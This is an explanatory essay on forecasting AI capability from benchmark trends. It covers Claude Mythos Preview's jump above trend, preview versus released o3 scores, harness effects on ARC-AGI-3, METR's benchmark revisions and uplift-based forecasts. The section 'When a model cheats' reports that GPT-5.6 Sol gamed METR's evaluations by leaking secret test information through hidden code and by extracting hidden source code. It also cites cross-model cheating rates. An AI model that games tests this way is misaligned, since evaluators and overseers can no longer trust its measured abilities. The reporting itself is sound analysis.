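A narrow prior around the trend suits a model that resembles its predecessors. If a developer announces a much larger model, the forecaster has reason to expect a larger deviation from the trend and should widen the prior before seeing any scores. Suppose a model scores 5.8 points above the trend on a capability index, and the measurement has an assumed standard deviation of 2 points. If the prior standard deviation is also 2 points, the forecaster raises the estimate of the model's capability by half of the excess, or 2.9 points. If it is 5 points, the forecaster raises the estimate by 5.0 points. Widening the prior afterwards because the score was surprising would count the same evidence twice.

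Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was such a model. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. It appears to be the first of a new tier, larger than the company's Opus models. To compare it with earlier models, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The company fitted a bent line to the scores of its record-setting models and tried the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the bend as before it, depending on where the bend was placed.

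At 4.3 times the old pace, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview contain more than eight months of progress at the old pace. But this figure comes from placing the bend at Opus 4.6, which leaves Mythos Preview as the only later model, so the new slope is little more than one jump divided by the time between two announcements. A later Anthropic fit put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year. That is a five-month lead, so the two months held about seven months of progress, or 3.6 times the usual amount. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the calculated speed-up would have been only 1.8 times.

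At the old pace, a milestone 40 points above where the trend stood in April 2026 was 35 months away. A one-off jump of 5.8 points cuts the wait to 30 months, and the same jump followed by progress at 4.3 times the old pace cuts it to 7 months.

Noise probably accounts for part of the jump. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has large error bars, and the size of the bend varied considerably when Anthropic changed the data or the method. METR's time horizons can't show how large the jump was, because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Eight months of progress at one doubling every 131 days would have raised Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 44, well above that limit. METR measured an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. By then, the slower trend from Opus 4.5 would have reached 11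 hours and the faster one 15, so the model was probably above the slower trend by an unknown amount.

Anthropic may also have tuned Mythos Preview to its own tests. It names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points to a graph by the technologist Ramez Naam on which the model is not far off the trend. But Naam reportedly used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale, and the figure for at least one older model doesn't match Epoch AI's.

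A separate index shows a jump of similar size. Epoch AI combined cybersecurity benchmarks into a single score and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Anthropic's choice of tests therefore can't fully explain the jump. But cybersecurity is one of the model's greatest strengths, so seven months probably overstates its lead in general capability. Epoch AI also found the April version much stronger than the early one, so METR's reading may understate the capability of the model that Anthropic's partners received.

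If most of the jump is real, Mythos Preview's larger size is an obvious explanation, and the results for the next Opus model support it. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that Opus 4.7 was weaker, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* scores it at 157 on the public index, one point more than Opus 4.6. At the public frontier's usual 14 points a year, the gain over the ten weeks between the two releases would have been nearly three points. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size, and that the gap is roughly the gain from moving to a larger tier.

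The argument that the model's size explains the jump would be stronger if Anthropic had published its training compute. Outsiders guess it was around 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. Anthropic may still have scaled up more than it usually does, in which case the jump would not be repeated until the company adds another tier of model.

Opus 4.7 provides little evidence against a lasting speed-up, because it came out only nine days after Mythos Preview and would hardly reflect any speed-up that model gave Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic denied that AI had caused the jump. In interviews, staff attributed the gains the company could identify to human research, with no significant help from the models of the time. Employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that doubling its overall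 progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large. The company also checked early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller than people had first thought. Anthropic withheld the details of the human advance, so outsiders can't judge whether it was a single discovery or a method that researchers can keep improving.

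Models from later in 2026 are a better test. Opus 4.8, from late May, still did not surpass Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic (2026). In June, Anthropic released the next model of the larger tier in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates it no more capable overall than Fable 5, but thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model matches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations and beats them on some.

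At the old pace, the Opus models would have needed until September to reach Mythos Preview's level. Opus 5 seems to have got there at least six weeks sooner, so progress on the smaller models had probably sped up by the summer. A single large training run alone can't explain that speedup, unless Anthropic used the larger model to train the smaller one. The comparison also depends on the test. Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, partly because Anthropic avoided some of the relevant training for Opus 5, according to thezvi.

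METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic also suggests a partly lasting speed-up. It puts the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, almost the same as the 1.86 that Anthropic calculated in April with the bend at Opus 4.5. The two results share some data, so they don't fully confirm each other. Still, the April estimate of 1.86, which used more models after the bend, held up much better than the estimate of 4.3, which relied on Mythos Preview alone. dprkay's alternative fit, a one-off jump followed by a pace about 1.6 times the old one, would also agree with what happened to the Opus models.

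Epoch AI's public index also supports the view that Anthropic was partly catching up. An OpenAI model from March 2026 had already scored 160 on it, four points more than Opus 4.6. A forecaster predicting the best model from any company should therefore count only the part of the jump above the OpenAI model's score.

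## How reliable are the first results for a new model?

The updating formula treats a new score as a measurement of the model with random error, but first results often have errors that aren't random. The company may have tested a version it never sells, or used a harness that older models didn't have. Testers may disagree about which answers should count. Confidence intervals don't account for these differences, which can be larger than the jump a forecaster is trying to measure.

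### The o3 preview and the released o3

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which a model must work out an unstated rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid of coloured squares. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs it and keeps 100 test puzzles out of public view. Scores had been low for years. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) lists 2% for GPT-4, 5% for GPT-4o and 21% for o1-preview.

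On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize and OpenAI announced that o3, which OpenAI had not yet released, had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, or 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the result a step change that should alter everyone's intuitions about AI. The model produced 6 samples per puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one. At the prices ARC Prize now assumes, those runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

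OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview, with less inference compute, no direct training on ARC-AGI puzzles, and extra tuning for use as a chatbot. Unlike the preview, it could also process images. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each change contributed to the drop from the preview's score.

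The high reasoning setting shows how easily a partial result can mislead. The released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles at that setting, and 82% of those, or about 30, were right. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, but a forecaster who saw only the 82% would have concluded that the released model matched the preview. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct, and the missing puzzles tended to be ones that o3 also failed at lower settings.

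Even the recorded cost of a test can change. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that o3's cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles cost $6,677. ARC Prize has since changed its assumed price twice and now lists $66,772. The new figure seems to be left over from the first change, because it implies a price of about $600 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while the other rows in the table use $80. At $80, the run would cost about $8,900. Token counts are a better record because they don't depend on prices.

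OpenAI's o3 result fell by an even larger proportion on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that o3 could solve 25% of them, but the released model solved about 10% in Epoch AI's test, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

The two tests used different sets of problems, an older one with 180 and a newer one with 290, according to Epoch AI, quoted in BusinessGhana. The different sets can't explain the whole gap if the newer one includes the older one. A model that solved 25% of 180 problems solved 45, so it would still score 15.5% on the larger set if it failed every added problem. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the model and how the testers ran it. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version more for speed and practical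 use.

Outsiders could not check the 25% score when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI also had an unusual relationship with the benchmark. It commissioned 300 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which concedes that Epoch AI should have communicated this more clearly. OpenAI owns the benchmark's content, according to Crouse in *OpenAI’s o3*.

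Mixing company and independent results can hide real progress. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put the best FrontierMath score at about 10% in early 2025 and about 25% that October. OpenAI's figure for December 2024 was also about 25%, so a forecaster who compared it with the October figure would see no progress in ten months. A forecaster who started from the 10% figure would see the odds of solving a problem triple by October.

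### An official assessment based on preview scores

Governments also received the preview scores as evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on advanced AI for policymakers, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Its 96 contributors finished writing on 5 December 2024, about two weeks before the o3 announcement. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note about o3 before publication in January.

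In a note in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests. A chart showed it far above previous models on four benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. He described its ARC-AGI score as a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He concluded that progress might stay fast or even speed up, and that more inference compute might overcome some earlier limits.

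Bengio was careful about what the scores implied. He called them early results, noted that there was no public information about o3's real-world abilities, and said that the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks. According to the chart's caption, some recent models, including o3, had benefited from extra inference compute, and he warned that this generally makes models more expensive to use. But he didn't mention that OpenAI had trained on ARC-AGI puzzles or that one of the two ARC-AGI runs used 172 times as much computation as the other, though ARC Prize had published both facts. Policymakers could easily have assumed that the model OpenAI was about to release would score just as high.

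The first update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, kept the report's main conclusion but relied on different evidence. It attributed much of the year's progress to reinforcement learning and inference compute, more than to larger models. It no longer discussed o3, ARC-AGI or FrontierMath, and instead cited increases in SWE-bench Verified scores, from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%, and in time horizons, from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from over 100 fields, the best score had risen from under 5% for models of early 2024 to about 26%.

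Bengio and colleagues also wrote much more about the weaknesses of benchmark scores. They warned that models may have seen test questions during training, and cited a finding that reasoning models' scores can fall by as much as 65% when researchers rephrase the questions. The note was right that progress would stay fast, although two of the scores behind it poorly predicted the released o3's performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again lists techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training as a growing source of progress.

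### One model, two harnesses

Even when testers use the released model, the harness can determine the score. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with simple games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with human players. Games can take hundreds of actions, so the score depends heavily on what the harness lets the model remember.

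In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the harness that ARC Prize used for its leaderboard, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the history when it gets too long. With these two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argued that tests should use these settings because its own products do.

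ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways when it came out in September. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves OpenAI's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the private games:

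| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best scores were 62.7% on the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, for about $19,000. A forecaster can't convert one score into the other with a fixed correction, because the difference ranges from 36 to 80 points for this one model. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points on the standard harness and less than one on the Provider Adapter.

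Which score to use depends on the forecast. A trend across models should keep the harness the same, so it should compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison was 7.8% with 99.9%, which TNW had also published. To forecast what customers can do with Astra, 99.9% is the better guide, because any developer can switch on the features that the Provider Adapter uses.

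But a high score in a tuned harness may not mean that a model is better than its rivals. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. That harness may have given Opus 5 more help than Astra had. Still, the result suggests that older models might also have scored far higher with better harnesses. If so, part of the jump to 99.9% came from improved harnesses.

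OpenAI also changed other scores in its launch post for Astra after publication. Fortune compared archived copies and found changes to five figures, according to TNW. The hallucination rate listed for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score listed for a competing model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and settings. An industry researcher said that last-minute changes are routine and suggested that companies should say what they changed.

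### When a model cheats

Cheating complicated the scoring when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. In one task it used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

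METR (2026) calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings, which is 20 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

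Each way of scoring cheating has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can make the estimated horizon too short. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. In terms of the updating formula, METR gave its own measurement almost no weight. That is reasonable for judging whether the model is dangerous, but a forecaster can't count METR's conclusion about Sol as new evidence that the trend continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

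The choice of rule also affects comparisons between companies. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark on which the probability of cheating ranges from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. A rule that counts cheating as failure would lower Grok's scores far more than Claude's. If newer models cheat more than older ones, the same rule will also make progress look slower. Telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating, so results also depend on the prompt.

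METR's result for Sol was not fully independent. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on non-public information. Outsiders have even less information when the models are secret, as with the three unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

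METR has since added much longer tasks to its task collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should make horizons depend less on a handful of results, but they don't settle how to score cheating. METR's post about the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

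### How to use a score that nobody has confirmed

A forecaster can still use early scores, as long as the forecast table shows what each one measures. A score reported by the developer should count as provisional until someone else has tested the released model. The entry should also name the exact version, the harness, the amount of computation and the date on which the forecaster copied the figure. For the o3 preview, it might have looked like this:

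| Item | Entry on 20 December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Result | 75.7% on the 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
| Version | Unreleased preview, trained on 75% of the public training puzzles |
| Computation | 6 samples per puzzle, 33.5 million tokens in total |
| Tester | ARC Prize, at computation levels chosen by OpenAI |
| Status | Provisional until ARC Prize tests the released model |

Although an outside organisation, ARC Prize, had run the test, this score was provisional because it came from a preview, and the model OpenAI eventually released might perform differently.

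The forecaster should then fit the trend with and without the provisional score. As a rough illustration, in an S-curve fitted by release date to the ARC-AGI-1 scores of GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview, the odds of solving a puzzle grow 4.4-fold a year. The curve predicts a best score of 28% for 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3. Adding the o3 preview's score of 75.7% raises the growth in odds to 11-fold a year and the prediction to 65%. The released o3 scored 53%, the best result of any public model ARC Prize had tested.

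The forecast that used the preview was 12 points too high, and the one that ignored it was 25 points too low. Averaging the log odds of the two forecasts with equal weight would have given 46%, an error of 7 points. Curves fitted to three or four scores deserve little trust, but this example shows why forecasters should usually give a provisional score some weight.

A forecaster can also rely mainly on the doubling time, which METR's researchers trust more than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although an error common to all the human times could make individual horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A final point as uncertain as Sol's could still change the slope of the trend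 line, and therefore the doubling time.

It also helps to decide in advance what result would confirm the provisional score. A score of 28% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about 4.5 points from chance alone. The forecaster could have decided in December that a score above 37% for the released o3 would confirm a break from the old trend, and that at least 55% would be consistent with the faster trend. At the medium setting, o3 scored well above the first threshold and narrowly missed the second.

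The rule should also specify the reasoning setting and how to score missing answers. At the medium setting, o3 failed to answer seven puzzles, which ARC Prize marked wrong, so its score could have been as high as 60%. Without a rule, people could have cited whichever score supported their view of the faster trend, from 41% at the low setting to 82% at the high one.

The main objection to waiting for confirmation is the delay. The first independent results for the released o3 came four months after the preview. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow by more than 80% in four months, so a forecaster who counts only confirmed results is always working with an outdated estimate of the frontier. METR also warns that it may measure a model long after its release or skip it entirely. Bengio wrote in his note on o3 that policymakers will often have to decide about imminent advances without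 much scientific evidence.

Acting on provisional scores is sometimes reasonable. A precaution is worth taking if *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the early result holds up, *L* is the loss the precaution would prevent if it does, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. If the loss would be ten times the cost, a probability above 10% is enough. A company could therefore reasonably tighten its security in response to a score that will probably turn out too high, while changing its central forecast only slightly.

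## What happens to a forecast when its benchmark runs out or is revised?

A trend in AI capability can change without any new model, because it depends on the tasks as well as on the models. When METR used a larger set of tasks in its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. That raised the estimated growth from tenfold to 17-fold a year, although the update mostly retested models that METR had already measured.

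### New tasks, different trend

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It removed or rewrote tasks mainly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or models could earn credit without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose:

| Model | Old horizon, minutes | New horizon, minutes | Change |
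|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5 came out 21 months after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. On the old figures, the horizon grew 16-fold between them, or one doubling every 159 days. On the new figures, it grew 59-fold, or one doubling every 109 days. A forecaster who compared GPT-4's old 8.5 minutes with GPT-5's new 214 minutes would get a doubling time of 138 days, which matches neither set of figures. No fixed correction can convert old horizons into new ones, because the changes range from −57% to +55%.

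METR also switched the software that runs its tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. But when METR compared five models' scores task by task, it found a difference larger than chance would explain for only two, GPT-4o and o3. It attributes most of the revision to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

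The new task collection gives more precise results for strong models. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate and is now 2.3 times. But METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and it acknowledges that the additions probably changed what the horizon measures. The confidence intervals account for chance in which tasks were drawn from a given pool, but not for a change in the pool itself.

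The long-run trend barely moved. METR retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before and kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The combined series still doubles every 196 days. Revisions matter most for trends fitted only to recent models, because a few models over a short period determine the slope. Forecasters use these same trends to judge whether a new class of model has sped up progress.

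METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at the 89-day pace it delays every later milestone by 29 days. It also flattens the trend if older figures stay the same. For example, it would lengthen the doubling time between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 from 116 to 122 days, a far smaller change to the trend than the new tasks had made.

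### When the tasks become too easy

Most benchmarks saturate visibly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Lee explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by giving correct answers. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Errors can also force testers to retire or correct a benchmark that still looks useful. In February 2026, OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, after an audit of 138 often-failed problems found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so some forecasters had overestimated the highest achievable score. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that fixed errors in 42% of the problems, so old and new scores shouldn't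 be plotted on the same trend line.

METR's time horizon has no maximum, but measuring it requires tasks that models fail. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Even after the January update, only 5 of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer.

Suppose a model's horizon depended on those five tasks alone. Solving three of them gives odds of success of 1.5 to 1, and solving four gives odds of 4 to 1. If success falls with task length as it did for o3, whose 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, solving the fourth task roughly triples the estimated horizon. If the model solves all five, the results place no upper limit on its horizon. METR's estimates use every task, which reduces this sensitivity but doesn't eliminate it. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing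 one task could have changed an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper end of the range METR could measure, so METR could say only that the model's time horizon was "at least 16 hours".

Entering exactly 16 hours in a forecast table could make progress look slower than it was, but leaving the model out would discard evidence. A forecaster can instead calculate how likely a result of at least 16 hours was under each trend. The 131-day trend predicted about 11 hours for Mythos Preview, and the 89-day trend predicted about 15. If a measured horizon typically differs from the trend by about one doubling, as the earlier calculation for Opus 4.6 implied, a result of 16 hours or more had a 31% chance under the slower trend and a 47% chance under the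 faster one. A forecaster who had considered the two trends equally likely would now give the faster one a 60% chance.

Longer tasks would solve the problem, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that, at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR pays up to $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, which would bring the cost to as much as $40,000. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, so a single task could cost $160,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

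METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that last eight hours or more, so it has to estimate how long the others take. Cotra, who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take METR's time horizon figure for Opus 4.6 literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

### Is every doubling equally hard?

Fitting a straight line through time horizons assumes that every doubling is the same amount of progress. That would be roughly right if each doubling in the time a task takes people made it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether it does in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

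METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The two statisticians replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = *α* − *β* · *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *α* is the model's ability, and *β* is a constant that all models share. The curve *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others, but it can't fall. In a more elaborate version, each task also has its own difficulty, so two 10-minute tasks needn't be equally hard.

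The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve by splitting the tasks into five groups, keeping similar tasks together, and predicting the results for each group from a fit to the other four. Both versions had smaller average errors than a METR-style straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the ones the flat stretch affects most. For some of these models, the new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

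The paper also shows that repeated runs provide less information than their number suggests, so running a model eight times on one task is a poor substitute for testing it on eight different tasks. If runs were independent, a model's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but they did so in 83%.

The flat stretch could mislead a forecaster who measures progress in human time. If ability improves steadily, horizons should grow quickly while the best models pass from 2 to 30 minutes and more slowly afterwards. A trend line fitted to the fast period would predict dates that are too early. METR's published horizons mostly avoid this problem by accident. METR's formula has no flat stretch, so its horizons are almost identical to Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the models' ability once the two are put on the same scale. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the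 exponential growth. The trend on METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to how fast ability is growing, but a worse one to the length of tasks models can do.

How difficulty rises with task length is unknown beyond METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must keep rising at the same rate. If it does, going from 30 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 2.5 doublings, or 219 days at the pace of one doubling every 89 days. It would take 439 days if each doubling in length added twice as much difficulty as before, and 110 days if it added half as much. The longest and shortest of these forecasts differ by 11 months, although all three assume that models improve equally fast.

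### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported results for public models on a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, the set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and the time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months.

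That is a tenfold increase a year, almost the same pace as on METR's original tasks but slower than the 17-fold increase that the January tasks gave for models since 2024. The lower figure is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because METR had changed the tasks again. A forecaster would need results for the same models on both sets to tell a change in the models from a change in the tasks.

The lengths of the long tasks also depend on estimates of human time, and an error that affects only the longest tasks changes the measured doubling time. Suppose METR estimates the short tasks correctly but puts the longest ones at twice their true length, and the best models move from the short tasks to the long ones within a year. The measured horizon grows by 3.3 doublings in that year, but one of them comes from the error, so the true doubling time is 5.1 months instead of the measured 3.6.

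Such an error could arise because METR gets its short and long times in different ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that METR pays a bonus to whoever finishes a task fastest. METR says this pushes the measured times towards the minimum a person could need. Estimated times may not share that bias, which would make the gap between short and long tasks look too large. A forecaster can check how much this matters by halving the estimated times, refitting the trend and seeing how far the forecast dates move.

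Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR included such tasks because AI research requires judgement, for example in choosing which question to study next. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to these choices because success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm.

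METR's earlier tasks contained little of this kind of work. METR rated them for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 features that make real work harder to specify or check. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the poor results, but said much more work was needed.

The test-design task can't yet support a forecast because every model scores zero. Those scores can't show whether models are improving, just as they couldn't if every model scored 100%. The next generation might produce its first useful design or still be far from one. The result also depends on what METR's staff consider useful, so measuring a trend would require them to apply the same standard from year to year.

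### Forecasting from uplift

Forecasters can also replace the benchmark with a measure that is closer to what they want to predict. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed how it predicts the arrival of what it calls an Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

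The group had previously based this forecast on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. It might be a month or many years, and the group isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the growth in horizons will speed up, and this can change the predicted date enormously.

Its preferred measure is now coding uplift, meaning the uplift in software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. If *U*₀ is today's uplift, *U* the uplift of an Automated Coder, and *T* the doubling time of uplift minus 1, the wait is

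*T* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*U*₀ − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that today's uplift is 2, that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

The exact uplift that defines an Automated Coder matters fairly little. The group's full model puts it at 32 instead of 20, which adds only three and a half months. Today's uplift and the doubling time matter much more:

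| Uplift today | Wait if uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | Wait if it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 months | 44 months |
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months |

Each of these values for today's uplift has some support. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement based on these and other sources, including a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

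METR's study, run in late 2025 with 57 developers, had other weaknesses. The developers chose which tasks to submit and reported their working time unreliably. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the study out for these reasons.

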